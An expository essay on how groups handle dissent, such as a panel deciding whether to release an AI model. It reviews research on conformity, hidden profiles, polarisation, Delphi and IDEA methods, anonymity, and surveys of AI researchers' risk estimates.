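The likely reason is that nobody can prove the answer to a value question. Someone who finds a flaw in a calculation can show it to ten people who missed it, and the engineer can at least open the test logs. Neither the physician nor her colleagues can prove whether 0.1% is the right limit or too strict, but her colleagues outnumber her. Once both sides have given their reasons, the others can only point out that she is holding up a decision everyone else supports. A company would increase this pressure by asking for a unanimous recommendation. However, the groups that decided a value question by majority were the least satisfied with both the discussion and the outcome.

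These findings have less support than Asch's. Denton's thesis on the same subject, *Task constraints and normative and informational influence in group decision making*, found a less clear pattern. All participants used more normative than informational influence in the last third of the discussion. Men in task-focused groups used normative influence more when the question had a correct answer, the opposite of what Kaplan and Miller would predict. Participants in groups that emphasised harmony reported more tension and more pressure to agree.

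In *The effects of information and social conformity on opinion change*, Mallinson and Hatemi (2018) asked 58 people about a local political issue. Of those who discussed it face to face for 30 to 45 minutes, 38% changed their opinion, compared with 8% of those who only read information that contradicted their view. The sample was small, and social pressure may not explain the whole gap, because discussion also gives people reasons to change their minds.

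If the two dissenters do not know about each other, each will probably take the other's silence for agreement. Each then believes eleven people accept the risk, when only ten do. If they find each other, neither has to be the only person delaying the launch, which should weaken the normative pressure. The engineer's support is not much evidence for the physician's limit, though, since he would tolerate 20 times as much risk as she would.

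### Information that only one member has

Group members may disagree because they know different things, without realising that this is the reason. In a *hidden profile*, the best option becomes apparent only when members combine what they know. Suppose the engineer has seen in the logs a failure that the company's summary omits, and the physician knows that the patients most at risk cannot check a chatbot's advice. Either fact alone might not change anyone's mind, but together they could favour a release restricted to hospitals.

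In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, Stasser and Titus (1985) gave students descriptions of three candidates for student body president. Candidate A had eight good points, four bad ones and four neutral ones. Candidates B and C each had four good points, four bad ones and eight neutral ones. The students read the descriptions, privately stated a preference and then met in groups of four to choose a candidate.

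In 18 groups, every member received all the information, and 83% of these groups chose option A. In the other 38 groups, each member learned only two of A's eight good points but all four bad ones. The four members together still had every fact, and the experimenters had warned them that their descriptions might differ. Only 18% of these groups chose A. In one version, which made B look best to most members, support for B rose from 61% before the discussion to 75% afterwards.

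Stasser and Titus give two reasons why discussion failed to correct the mistake. A fact that only one member knows is less likely to come up, just as a rare idea is in brainstorming. Members also tend to remember and mention facts that support the option they already prefer. Students whose groups had received partial information remembered more good points about the winner after the discussion than before it, although most had already read those points.

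In 25 groups, three members favoured one candidate and the fourth favoured another, and the fourth member's candidate never won. Seven of the groups with partial information chose A, and all seven had started with at least two members who preferred A. The experimenters had not assigned people to groups by preference, so this doesn't prove that a second supporter made the difference, though it fits Asch's finding about allies. Two dissenters were also half of a four-person group, but they would be only a sixth of a panel of twelve.

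This finding has also replicated well. *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (Lu, Yuan and McLeod, 2012) pooled 65 studies. Groups mentioned far more of what all members knew than of what only one member knew, and groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the best option than groups in which everyone had full information. In *Information pooling* (Winquist and Larson, 1998), groups of three decided which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. Their decisions were better only when they discussed more of the unshared information.

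Mentioning a fact does not always change people's minds. Later experiments gave people all the information and removed the problems of group discussion, but many still kept their first choice because they judged new facts by whether those facts fitted it. The researchers estimated that this alone would make almost half of groups fail. So if the physician tells the panel about the patients, the others may treat it as a minor point because they have already decided that the release is safe.

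Knowing each other may help the two dissenters here. In *Group composition and decision making*, Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale asked groups to identify the suspect in a criminal case. Strangers did best when everyone had the same clues. When members had different clues, groups did best if all three members, or two of the three, already knew each other, because they pooled what they knew. The experiment tested acquaintance, not shared dissent, but an engineer and a physician who have talked would at least know which facts the other has. Either could then prompt the group to ask the other about facts that might otherwise go unmentioned, such as what the physician knows about the patients.

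Stasser and Titus call A the best candidate only because the available information favoured A, and they note that there may be no correct choice. On the release panel, giving everyone full information would only ensure that people with different values were judging the same facts.

### Group polarisation

When most members of a group already lean the same way, discussion tends to move the group further in that direction, an effect psychologists call *group polarisation*. Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman studied it in *Are Juries Less Erratic than Individuals?* with 3,048 citizens of Phoenix, Arizona, in 509 mock juries of about six people. Jurors first recorded their own judgements about punitive damages, the money that a defendant must pay as a punishment, and then deliberated.

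Juries were more lenient than their members had been individually when the misconduct was less serious, but harsher, often much harsher, when it was moderately or very serious. In 21% of cases, the jury's verdict was at least as high as the highest that any member had favoured beforehand, whereas an average of the members' judgements could never exceed the highest one.

Exxon paid for the research while it was appealing a $5 billion punitive award for the Exxon Valdez oil spill, so it had an interest in evidence that juries are erratic. Schkade and colleagues state that the company was not responsible for their analysis or conclusions. Earlier experiments had also found the same kind of shift on many other topics. But the size of the shift in dollar awards is a poor guide to other questions, because awards have no upper limit, while a rating from 1 to 5 leaves much less room to move.

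The two main explanations correspond to the two kinds of influence. The first, developed by Burnstein and Vinokur, is that members hear new arguments mostly for the side they already favour. Suppose each of the ten supporters of the release knows three reasons for it, two that everyone knows and one that nobody else does. If they share everything, each hears nine new reasons in favour. The two dissenters might add one each against. The second explanation is that people move once they see where the others stand, to keep in step with the group or slightly ahead of it. Schkade and colleagues point out that people's views also shift when they learn what others think, even without discussion. Both processes seem to operate, and most research finds that arguments have the stronger and more consistent effect.

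After an hour's discussion, the ten supporters may therefore feel surer of the release or tolerate a higher risk. A moderator and balanced information can prevent such a shift, but an ordinary meeting may have neither. Dissenters who don't know about each other each face a more confident majority. If they discuss their worries in advance, they might polarise as well. The engineer could give the physician new reasons to distrust the tests, and she could persuade him to lower his limit. They would find it easier to hold out, but the others might find it easier to dismiss their position as extreme.

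### Consistent minorities

The French social psychologist Serge Moscovici thought that researchers paid too much attention to majorities, since new ideas usually start with a few people. In *Influence of a Consistent Minority on the Responses of a Majority in a Color Perception Task*, Moscovici, Lage and Naffrechoux (1969) reversed Asch's design by putting the accomplices in the minority. Two accomplices sat with four ordinary participants and called blue slides green. The participants also answered "green" about 8% of the time when the accomplices said it for all 36 slides, but only about 1% of the time when the accomplices said it for two thirds of them.

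A consistent minority moved people, but much less often than Asch's majorities had. Moscovici argued that people compare themselves with a majority to see whether they fit in, whereas a minority that will not give way makes them wonder what it has noticed. Any change of mind may then be private or come later. A meta-analysis by Wood and colleagues (1994), covering 97 studies, supports part of this account. Minorities influenced private and indirect measures of opinion more than they influenced what people said in front of the minority.

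The psychologist Charlan Nemeth argued that dissent can improve a group's thinking even when the dissenter is wrong. In an experiment by Nemeth and Kwan (1987), people looked for words in strings of letters. Those who learned that most of their group had found a word by reading backwards concentrated on reading backwards too. Those who learned that only one person had done so tried reading forwards, backwards and in mixed order, and found more words. A minority on a panel deciding whether to release an AI model might similarly prompt the others to think of staged release or extra safeguards, even if none of them adopts the minority's limit on risk.

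Dissent can also help groups solve hidden profiles. Stasser and Titus found that, contrary to their expectation, splitting a group's initial support between B and C did not help it discover A's merits. But Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2006) did find a benefit from disagreement, in a study of 135 groups of three that had to choose a job applicant. Groups whose members agreed on the wrong applicant at the start almost never found the right one. Groups that disagreed found the right one more often, even if none of their members had initially preferred that person, mainly because they discussed the information more thoroughly.

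The two dissenters resemble Moscovici's accomplices most closely if they know about each other and agree on a position they can both maintain. They might both say the company should not release the model to the general public yet, and each give a different reason. If they don't know about each other, the physician may look like one person with an unusual opinion. The engineer may look inconsistent if he offers to accept the release after another test, although that offer follows from his limit of 2%.

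### Devil's advocates

A company that hears no dissent can appoint a *devil's advocate*, who argues against the favoured option whatever they personally believe. *Uncovering hidden profiles* reports that groups using this technique made better decisions than groups in free discussion. The groups with a devil's advocate also had more personal conflict, which could make a decision harder to carry out. Similar experiments suggest that the benefit shrinks when the best option is harder to identify.

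*Devil's Advocate Versus Authentic Dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared appointed devil's advocates with people who held the minority view. The study tested three versions of the advocate role. The group knew that the advocate privately agreed with the assigned position, knew that the advocate disagreed with it, or did not know either way. Sincere dissenters prompted more and better solutions than advocates did in any of the three versions. In related work, Nemeth and colleagues found that a devil's advocate led people to think of further arguments for the view they already held. These people may have felt that they had examined the matter because they had answered an objection, even though nobody had needed to defend it in earnest.

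These results are compatible with the finding that appointing a critic improves on free discussion, since an appointed critic can be better than none but worse than a sincere one. Far fewer studies directly compare sincere and appointed dissent than replicate Asch's experiments, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

Among the twelve advisers, an appointed critic would be most useful if both dissenters were going to stay silent. A manager assigned to oppose the release might think of the patients who never agreed to bear the risk. If the physician is willing to speak, the exercise could work against her, because the others may feel they have already dealt with her objection. If she and the engineer each know that the other objects, they have less need of an appointed critic. If the engineer thinks he is alone, he could volunteer for the role and voice his doubt without his manager knowing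 that he believes it, but his colleagues would then have less reason to take it seriously.

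## Trials of anonymous and staged procedures

The engineer would not have to pose as a devil's advocate if he could state his doubt anonymously. Several procedures allow this, and most also work in stages, so that people form a judgement before they hear what the others think. In trials since the 1960s, staged procedures have usually produced more ideas than open discussion, and often more accurate estimates. Anonymity alone makes people more critical in some settings, but there is little sign that it leads groups to better decisions.

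### Three kinds of anonymity

A participant can be anonymous to the other participants, to the organiser or employer, or to the public, and a procedure may provide one of these protections without the others. If the twelve advisers discuss the release around a table and the company tells the public only that it consulted a panel, outsiders cannot tell who objected, but the engineer's manager can. If the advisers instead fill in an online form through their company accounts, they cannot see each other's answers, but the company can look up every one.

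The engineer needs protection from his manager, who is a fellow participant and also represents his employer. The physician might prefer to be less anonymous, at least to the public. If the company names her as an adviser and reports that the panel was broadly comfortable, readers will assume she was too.

It is hard to keep respondents anonymous to the organiser across repeated questionnaires, because somebody has to match each person's answers from one round to the next. A company can let an outside body hold the names and pass on only the answers. Unsigned paper ballots avoid recording names, but then nobody can tell who changed their mind. Another option is randomised response, in which chance determines some of the answers, so no single answer reliably reveals the respondent's view.

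### The nominal group technique

André Delbecq and Andrew Van de Ven developed the nominal group technique in the late 1960s. The release panel might use it in a session.

1. The facilitator asks one question, such as "What could make this release unacceptable?", and the advisers write down their answers in silence for ten minutes.
2. Each adviser in turn reads out one item, which the facilitator writes on a board in the adviser's own words. They keep going round the table until nobody has anything to add.
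3. The group goes through the board item by item. Members may ask what an item means or say briefly why it matters, but they may not argue it off the list.
4. Each adviser privately picks the five most important items and ranks them, giving five points to the first and one point to the fifth.
5. The facilitator adds up the points. In some versions, the group then discusses the totals and votes again.

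Silent writing prevents production blocking, and reading items out in turn puts the physician's point on the board before the conversation moves on. The engineer benefits less because he must read his own item aloud in front of his manager, and only his vote is secret. A facilitator could instead collect unsigned cards and read them all out.

In 1974, Van de Ven and Delbecq compared the nominal group technique with the Delphi method and ordinary discussion, using sixty groups of seven people. Each group wrote a job description for student counsellors in university dormitories. People disagree about what such counsellors are for, and nobody can prove an answer right, so the task was closer to a value question than most brainstorming topics. Groups using either structured procedure produced more ideas than the discussion groups, and members were most satisfied with the nominal group technique.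 Neither measure shows what happened to an idea that only one member supported.

The points system can easily hide an idea that only one person chooses. Suppose twelve advisers each rank five items, giving five points to the first and one to the last, for a total of 180 points. If the physician puts "the patients have not agreed to this risk" first and nobody else chooses it, it gets five points, the same as an item that five people put last. A facilitator can show the difference by also reporting how many people chose each item and how they ranked it.

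The discussion before the vote is another weak point. Burton (1987), in *The Acute Susceptibility of Nominal Grouping to Negativity*, found that even slight negativity could significantly influence the final vote. If a manager sighs, "We've been through consent already," the physician's item stays on the board, but people who had been considering it may no longer vote for it.

### The Delphi method

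Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. Dalkey and Helmer (1963), in *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*, stated its purpose as obtaining "the most reliable opinion consensus" of a group of experts. Seven experts answered a series of questionnaires about how many atomic bombs it would take to cut American munitions production by a given amount. Between rounds, the experimenters gave each expert information and reasoning from the others without naming the source. The highest estimate was at first a hundred times the lowest, but by the end it was about twice the lowest. The experiment could not show whether the estimates had become more accurate, because nobody could check the answer.

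*Experiments in Group Prediction* (Dalkey, 1968) describes a series of RAND experiments in which the feedback was usually a statistical summary and the group's final answer was also a statistic, such as a median. In most of the experiments, opinions converged markedly from round to round.

Later researchers tested whether convergence improves accuracy. Rowe and Wright (1999) tallied the results in *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool*. Delphi groups did better than interacting groups in five studies and worse in one, with two ties. Researchers also compared them with "statistical groups", formed by combining people's separate answers. Delphi groups did better in twelve of these studies and worse in two, again with two ties. Delphi had no consistent advantage over other structured procedures.

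A count of studies does not measure the size of the advantage. Rowe and Wright also caution that the typical laboratory version differs in important ways from the original method, which makes these results hard to generalise to "Delphi" as a whole. Feedback does not always help, either. In 1973, Gustafson and colleagues asked people to estimate the probability that someone of a given height or weight was male or female. After participants saw the other members' answers, their second estimates were no better than their first, and sometimes worse.

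One explanation for Delphi's successes is that people who know little about a question move towards the group's answer while those who know more keep their own, so the median shifts towards the better-informed members. This explanation gives no reason to expect value judgements to improve, because people who hold firm on how much risk to tolerate may be stubborn or may care more about the patients.

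### Feeding back a median or reasons

*Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) describes a version with four questionnaires. The organiser reports the interquartile range, which contains the middle half of the answers, and anyone outside it must either defend their answer or reconsider it.

Suppose each of the twelve advisers states the highest chance of serious failure they would tolerate. The physician says 0.1% and the engineer 2%. The other ten say 3, 3, 4, 5, 5, 5, 5, 8, 10 and 10%. The median is 5%, and the middle half of the answers lies between 3% and 6.5%. The physician learns that the median is fifty times her own figure and that she must explain her answer. An adviser who said 5% does not have to explain, although that answer is also a value judgement.

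A panelist can change a number in a second, but defending it takes half an hour and may achieve nothing. If the physician and the engineer both give in and enter 3%, the median stays at 5% but the lowest answer rises from 0.1% to 3%. Executives reading the final round would then conclude that nobody on the panel had a strict limit.

People who are shown the group's median learn how far they are from the others, but get no argument to assess. The median can still be useful evidence about an estimate, but on a value judgement it mostly exerts normative influence (pressure to conform), even though nobody in the group can see who disagrees.

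Reasons work differently because members can assess them. If the physician writes that the patients never agreed to bear the risk, a colleague who set his limit at 5% may realise that he had thought only about the number of people harmed. She, in turn, may learn that many patients have no doctor to ask, and raise her limit. In a 1996 experiment by Rowe and Wright, people who received reasons changed their forecasts less often than people who received only statistics, but the changes they made tended to improve the forecasts.

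Sharing participants' reasons with the group can still favour the majority, as discussion does, because ten supporters will usually submit more comments than two dissenters. An organiser can reduce this imbalance by listing each distinct reason once, without saying how many people gave it.

### The IDEA protocol

The IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") combines anonymous estimates with open discussion. As Hemming describes it in *The IDEA Protocol and performance weighting for expert elicitation*, the organiser recruits a diverse group, whose members first study the question on their own and submit a private estimate. They then see everyone's anonymous estimates and discuss them with a facilitator. Finally, each member makes a second private estimate, and the organiser combines these mathematically.

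To estimate a quantity, each member gives the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and how confident they are that the truth lies within that range. The members don't have to agree. They use the discussion to compare evidence and check whether they have understood the question the same way. On the release panel, they might discover that half of them count any hospital admission as a "serious failure" while the rest count only deaths.

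*Investigate Discuss Estimate Aggregate for structured expert judgement* (Hanea, McBride and colleagues, 2017) reports a test of the IDEA protocol on forecasts of geopolitical events, in which it performed well against other ways of combining judgements. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* reports a test on the Great Barrier Reef. The researchers randomly divided 76 participants with varying expertise into eight groups, which answered remotely. They asked the participants to estimate 14 future physical and biological events, then scored the estimates once the events had happened. The groups' pooled judgements almost always beat those of individuals, and both improved after discussion and a second estimate.

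The protocol suits the engineer because he disagrees with his colleagues about the chance of failure as well as the limit. He may have seen a failure that the others learn about only in the discussion. He can describe what the logs show without revealing what he thinks of the release, then enter his second estimate in private. But the physician may hear an hour of arguments for a higher limit before she answers again. If organisers keep the first answers, they can at least see how much the discussion changed her answer.

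### Accuracy as a test

Researchers could score the reef forecasts against what later happened, and the studies that Rowe and Wright counted also had answers to compare with the estimates. Researchers cannot score the physician's limit this way. Even if the company releases the model and nobody is harmed, she may have been right that it should not have exposed patients to the risk.

The trials therefore support using Delphi or IDEA for the advisers' estimates of *p*, the chance of serious failure, but give much weaker support for using them to settle *t*, the chance each adviser would tolerate. A company that treats convergence on *t* as success may be encouraging the pressure that made the dissenters give in.

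Other tests would suit value judgements better. The organiser could ask people who changed their answer which reason persuaded them, and it would be worrying if several couldn't name one. Dissenters could read the draft report and say whether it states their view the way they would. A company could also randomly assign similar panels to different procedures, ask every member for a private judgement beforehand, and check how many of the rarer judgements appear in each panel's report.

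### Anonymous computer-supported meetings

Researchers have also studied anonymity with electronic brainstorming systems, often with all participants in the same room. They can run the same meeting with or without names on the comments, which lets them separate the effect of anonymity from the effect of typing.

*The effects of anonymity on GDSS group process with an idea-generating task* (Jessup, Connolly and Galegher, 1990) found that anonymous group members wrote more comments than named ones. They were also more critical and probing, and more likely to build on other people's ideas. In another 1990 experiment, *Effects of Anonymity and Evaluative Tone on Idea Generation in Computer-Mediated Groups*, an accomplice of the researchers typed either critical or supportive comments. Anonymous groups with a critical accomplice produced the most original solutions, though their average solution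 was no better than in other groups. People were most satisfied when they worked under their own names with a supportive accomplice.

*Social processes and group decision making* (Postmes and Lea, 2000) pooled 12 studies covering 332 groups and 1,432 people. The table shows each outcome's correlation with anonymity. A correlation of 0.1 is considered small and 0.5 large, and a negative correlation means anonymous groups scored lower.

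| Outcome | Number of studies | Correlation with anonymity |
|---|---|---|
| Critical remarks | 6 | 0.51 |
| Total number of statements | 9 | 0.17 |
| Original solutions | 10 | 0.12 (not significant) |
| Satisfaction | 7 | −0.01 (not significant) |
| Decision quality | 8 | −0.02 (not significant) |
| Members' rating of the system's effectiveness | 3 | −0.28 |

Anonymity had a large effect on criticism but no detectable effect on decisions. Earlier reviews had found that groups using decision-support software made better decisions than groups without it. Postmes and Lea suggest that this benefit came from members typing at the same time, or from the structure the software imposed.

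The increase in criticism is also hard to interpret because none of the studies examined what people were criticising. In the three studies that measured both criticism and perceived effectiveness, groups that made more critical remarks rated the system as much less effective, so some members may have been complaining about the software. Anonymity reliably increased criticism only where members could see each other. Jessup and Tansik, in *Decision Making in an Automated Environment*, had twenty groups of four work either in one room or apart. According to Postmes and Lea, anonymous members were more critical than named ones when they sat together but less critical when apart. A company therefore cannot assume that an anonymous form sent to employees at home will draw out objections as an anonymous system in a meeting room might.

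Postmes and Lea think anonymity has two opposite effects. It protects people from punishment, which helps those who disagree with the group's norms. But it can also make people see themselves less as individuals and more as members of the group, which strengthens norms they already share. On this view, anonymity should help the physician if she regards the company's enthusiasm for the launch as somebody else's. An engineer who is proud of his team might follow its enthusiasm even more closely, even though he would be free to object.

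Most of the groups in these studies had met only for the experiment and worked together for 30 or 40 minutes. *Experiments in group decision making, 3* (1989) is closer to company life because its participants were groups of managers in a large, conservative corporation with a strong culture. They used pen names in computer conferences to discuss choice dilemmas, which typically ask how likely success must be before one should recommend a risky action. That is close to asking for the advisers' *t*. Hiltz, Turoff and Johnson saw some support for the idea that pen names reduced inhibitions, and thought such forms of anonymity could be a useful option. But the managers were peers discussing hypothetical cases, and none of them was defending a real launch date.

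### The costs of anonymity

Anonymous people can be careless about what they say because they don't have to defend it. Postmes and Lea describe an anonymous session in which one member kept typing silly comments and a second joined in. The third member pleaded with them to return to the task, then gave up and joined in too. On a release panel, an anonymous adviser could claim that the tests were faked and never have to produce evidence. The executives who make the final decision should be named, because the people affected need to know who is responsible.

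Anonymity also hides facts that would help readers weigh a comment. "The safeguards are adequate" means more from someone who spent a month trying to break them, and perhaps less from someone with $10 million in company shares. The organiser could label each comment with the writer's role and financial interests, but each label makes the writer easier to identify.

In a team of eight, people may be able to tell who wrote a comment without the label. If only two people have read the logs, a comment about a failure on page 40 must have come from one of them. The physician is the only doctor on the panel, so anything she writes about patients will sound like her. An organiser can rewrite comments to remove such clues, but this can weaken an objection, for example by replacing her description of particular patients with "some patients may be at risk". Authors should at least see the rewritten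 version before anyone else does.

Follow-up questions are also difficult. Suppose the physician writes that a 1% risk is too high for people who have not agreed to it. In a meeting, somebody could ask whether she would accept 1% if they had agreed. In a Delphi study, nobody can ask her until the next round, and with a single unsigned ballot nobody can ask her at all. Pen names solve part of the problem, because others can reply to "Adviser 7" without knowing who that is. Readers can also tell whether two similar objections come from two people or from one.

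Anonymous participants cannot use their reputation or position to persuade others. *Anonymity and consensus in computer-supported group decision making* (2000) reports that members of anonymous groups adapted by writing more persuasive messages, putting more effort into managing the discussion and finding ways to label one another. Anonymity had no significant effect on how many groups reached consensus. Losing the influence of reputation and position should affect a respected manager more than a junior engineer, so anonymity may benefit a minority view.

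### Delphi studies of AI risk and governance

The largest recent example is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), for which Saeri, Graham and colleagues recruited 272 experts from 37 countries to rate 24 AI risks in three rounds between September and November 2025. Only nine said they worked for a frontier AI company, meaning one that develops the most advanced systems. Most of the experts (214, or 79%) completed all three rounds.

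Between rounds, the experts saw charts of how everyone had answered, an AI-generated summary of the comments, and the comments themselves without names. Many panellists are named as co-authors of the study, but nobody can match them to their answers. The researchers pre-filled each person's earlier answers, so a dissenter who wanted to keep an unusual rating did not have to enter it again.

Saeri and colleagues declared consensus on who is vulnerable to a risk and who is responsible for addressing it when at least 90% of ratings lay within one point of the median on a five-point scale. A majority also had to choose the median itself (more than 60% in the main text, more than 50% in the supplement). Even under this strict rule, a panel can reach consensus while up to a tenth of its members disagree completely.

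Drop-out can also turn disagreement into consensus. Suppose ten of the twelve advisers rate the release 4 out of 5 and the two dissenters, including the physician, rate it 1. Then 83% of the answers lie within a point of the median, which is too few for consensus. If the physician skips the last round, the share rises to ten out of eleven, or 91%, which counts as consensus although nobody has changed their mind. *The Human-AI Hybrid Delphi Model* (2025) cites reports that some Delphi studies lost more than 90% of their participants. Organisers should therefore compare the first answers of those who left with those of the participants who stayed.

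Saeri and colleagues did not force the panel to agree. They describe the disputes over vulnerability as largely empirical, since better evidence could in principle settle them, and the disputes over responsibility as largely normative. For example, whether a company that supplies computing power should answer for harm done by somebody else's model depends partly on one's view of blame. The panel mostly assigned high responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI, but the supplement also quotes an expert who thought users should bear more of it. That expert compared AI to a knife and argued that if the law held knife makers responsible for stabbings, they would end up selling only blunt knives.

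The researchers chose three to five comments per risk. One criterion was that a comment reflect a pattern among several experts, so a reason given by only one expert was less likely to be quoted. The researchers have published the study's data, but most readers will see only the selected comments.

The experts also estimated how likely each risk was to cause a catastrophe within five years, such as more than a million deaths. If organisations took no additional measures, the average estimate was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. Saeri and colleagues write that many risk-management frameworks would treat 10% as intolerable. They had not asked the experts how much risk they would tolerate, so this conclusion combines the panel's *p* with a *t* taken from elsewhere. The experts also disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophe, which the averages do not show. In *Mapping U.S. Federal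 AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026), other researchers nevertheless compare the results with the coverage of American federal AI policy to look for gaps.

A *policy Delphi* is designed to map disagreement rather than reduce it. Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025), in *Governing rapid technological change*, used one in 2024 to study the future of AI governance in Europe. They invited 203 experts. Twenty-two answered the first questionnaire, 19 answered the second, and 12 answered both. The researchers let newcomers join in the second round to widen the range of opinion, so 29 people took part in all. The experts did not know who else was taking part, but the researchers did because they had to check who had answered both questionnaires.

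Ojanen and colleagues did not send the detailed first-round results back to members for them to revise their answers. Dissenters therefore faced no pressure to move towards the median answer, but nobody had to respond to their reasons.

For several statements, the questionnaire asked separately how probable and how desirable the outcome was. Of the experts who answered, 81% thought it likely that AI would develop too fast for governments to keep up, and 86% thought this undesirable. Asking only whether they "agreed" would have mixed the two judgements.

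Even this study's summary labels can hide a minority. One statement was that governments and others would severely restrict larger and more capable models over safety concerns. The results table labels this outcome "desirable to neutral", with a low level of consensus, because 67% of the answers fell into those two categories. Another 24% of the answers rated it undesirable, which readers can see only in the full distribution printed in the same table.

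In the second round, 80% of the experts disagreed that EU policy should continue to rely on industry self-regulation, and 10% agreed. Only one respondent in that round came from industry, so support for self-regulation may be much more common among companies than on the panel.

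## Surveys and interviews of AI developers

Few members of those Delphi panels worked at frontier AI companies. Surveys and interviews have reached many more developers, who disagree widely about risk. The apparent size of each side depends heavily on how the question is worded and who replies. Most of these surveys reach only people who publish research papers, so they may miss engineers who read test logs but have never published.

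### Practitioners compared with the public

A few months before ChatGPT appeared, *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI* (Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues, 2022) compared the priorities of 743 US residents, 755 crowdworkers and 175 AI practitioners. The residents matched the US census in age, gender, race, region and income. Crowdworkers do small paid tasks online, such as labelling data for training AI. Each person picked the five most important of twelve values and rated some of them in settings such as a clinic that predicts disease or a service that recommends films. They then said which value should take priority when two conflicted.

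Among the US residents, 76% put safety in their top five values, and more than 60% chose performance, privacy and accountability. Practitioners chose safety and performance less often, and fairness, inclusiveness, dignity and solidarity more often. They also rated most values lower in the particular settings. All three groups agreed on some conflicts between values, putting safety ahead of autonomy and transparency, and privacy ahead of performance.

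Politics and demographics explain part of the gap. Among the practitioners, 52% called themselves liberal, compared with 26% of the residents, and this accounts for about 27% of the difference over fairness. The practitioner sample also had fewer women and Black respondents, who tended to rate the values as more important, and this accounts for about 15% of the practitioners' lower ratings. Jakesch and colleagues did not ask what people understood by each value, so some of the remaining gap may come from people interpreting the same word differently.

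The practitioners were also an unusual sample. The researchers recruited 156 of the 175 through an open call on Twitter and the other 19 through mailing lists at a large technology company. People who answer a call about responsible AI may well care more about fairness than their colleagues do. After removing everyone who failed more than one attention check, the researchers had 516 residents, 607 crowdworkers and only 140 practitioners.

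None of the settings involved a general-purpose chatbot, and someone who rates safety as "very important" has not committed to a limit on risk. Still, the company in the example would be unwise to assume that its eight staff members weigh safety as the public would.

### Two questions about extinction

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports an October 2023 survey, organised by AI Impacts, of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction.

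The researchers asked random subsets of respondents different versions of the question. One subset gave a median probability of 5% that future advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Another gave a median of 10% that people's inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcome. The second probability should not be higher, because losing control is only one way AI could cause that outcome. Different people answered each version, so nobody contradicted themselves, but mentioning a specific cause may have made the outcome easier to imagine.

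In the summer of 2024, a team at University College London (UCL) surveyed AI researchers about their worries. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analyses answers from 4,260 researchers, in what the team believes is the largest survey of its kind. The team asked the open-ended question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and sorted the 3,718 answers into categories by hand. The most common worries were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). Only 3.4%, or about 126 people, named existential risk, the danger that advanced AI will cause an irreversible catastrophe.

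A question about someone's greatest worry cannot show that they are unconcerned about everything else, and the AI Impacts figures do not show that researchers think mostly about extinction. Some readers have still taken the UCL results as evidence against the earlier ones. The UCL team's own summary, Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, is subtitled "Our survey suggests not".

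A person's greatest worry depends on how bad an outcome would be, how soon it might come and what the person cares about, as well as how likely it is. An engineer who sees a 10% chance of extinction this century, and a near certainty of faked videos at the next election, might name the videos. If 40% of researchers gave extinction at least a 10% chance, and one in twelve of those named it as their greatest worry, 3.3% of all researchers would name it. The same people could therefore have produced both results.

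The way a question is asked can also influence the answer. People who have never thought about extinction will usually give a number if a form asks for one, and people who have thought about it may not remember to mention it in an empty box. The UCL team also gave its respondents a list of possible harms. Use of people's data without consent was among the top three choices, alongside disinformation and cybercrime, but in the empty box only 4.0% of answers mentioned privacy and 1.1% mentioned training data. These results are compatible, because people could select several harms from the list but name only one in the box. Still, a company that used only one format would get a very different idea of how much its staff care about data depending on which it chose.

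Sorting answers into categories is a form of aggregation. O'Donovan and colleagues had separate categories for disempowerment (1.0%) and for alignment and control (4.0%), which covered worries about whether AI will serve human interests and stay under human control. The AI Impacts question grouped severe disempowerment with extinction. Adding both categories to the UCL headline figure would more than double it, to at most 8.4%, which is still a small minority. The total could be lower because the researchers could put one answer in up to three categories.

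The full table also preserves very rare views. About 1% of answers expressed worry that AI progress might stall. About 0.1%, or roughly four people, objected that nobody asks the public before deploying AI. A questionnaire writer might not have thought to offer either view as an option.

O'Donovan and colleagues object that asking researchers for probabilities treats them as if they had special access to the future, and hides their uncertainty. Grace and colleagues themselves warn that AI experts are not necessarily good forecasters, and that their predictions are not a reliable guide to the truth. But a list of worries cannot replace an estimate when a company must decide whether to release a model. The panel needs each adviser's *p*, the chance of serious failure, and *t*, the highest chance they would tolerate. AI Impacts asked for something like *p* but not *t*, and the UCL team asked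 for neither.

### Wording and thresholds

Extinction is unfamiliar, so unstable answers about it are perhaps not surprising. Grace and colleagues found an even larger effect when they asked about the pace of progress. Some researchers estimated when machines would do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. Others were asked the same about every *occupation*, and the corresponding date was 2116. An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so the dates should be close. The questions also differed in other ways. For example, only people asked about occupations had first considered particular jobs, such as surgeon and lorry driver.

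A cleaner comparison varied only the question format. The researchers gave half of the respondents a set of years and asked how likely a milestone was by each. They gave the other half a set of probabilities and asked for the years. For the question about tasks, the 50% point was 34 years away in the first format and 17 years away in the second. The release panel could have the same problem with value judgements. Asking "What is the highest chance of failure you would tolerate?" may produce a different limit from asking "Would you tolerate 1%?", because the second question gives respondents a number to start from.

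Organisers can also change the meaning of an answer when they report it. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies expert predictions, asked members of an expert panel what percentage of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that progress had been slow, moderate or rapid. It then presented the average answers as the chance of each scenario, including 23% for rapid progress. A 2025 forum post, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, pointed out the mismatch. A member who is sure that 23 panellists in 100 will choose "rapid" expects most of the panel to say that progress was slower, which is different from giving rapid progress a 23% chance.

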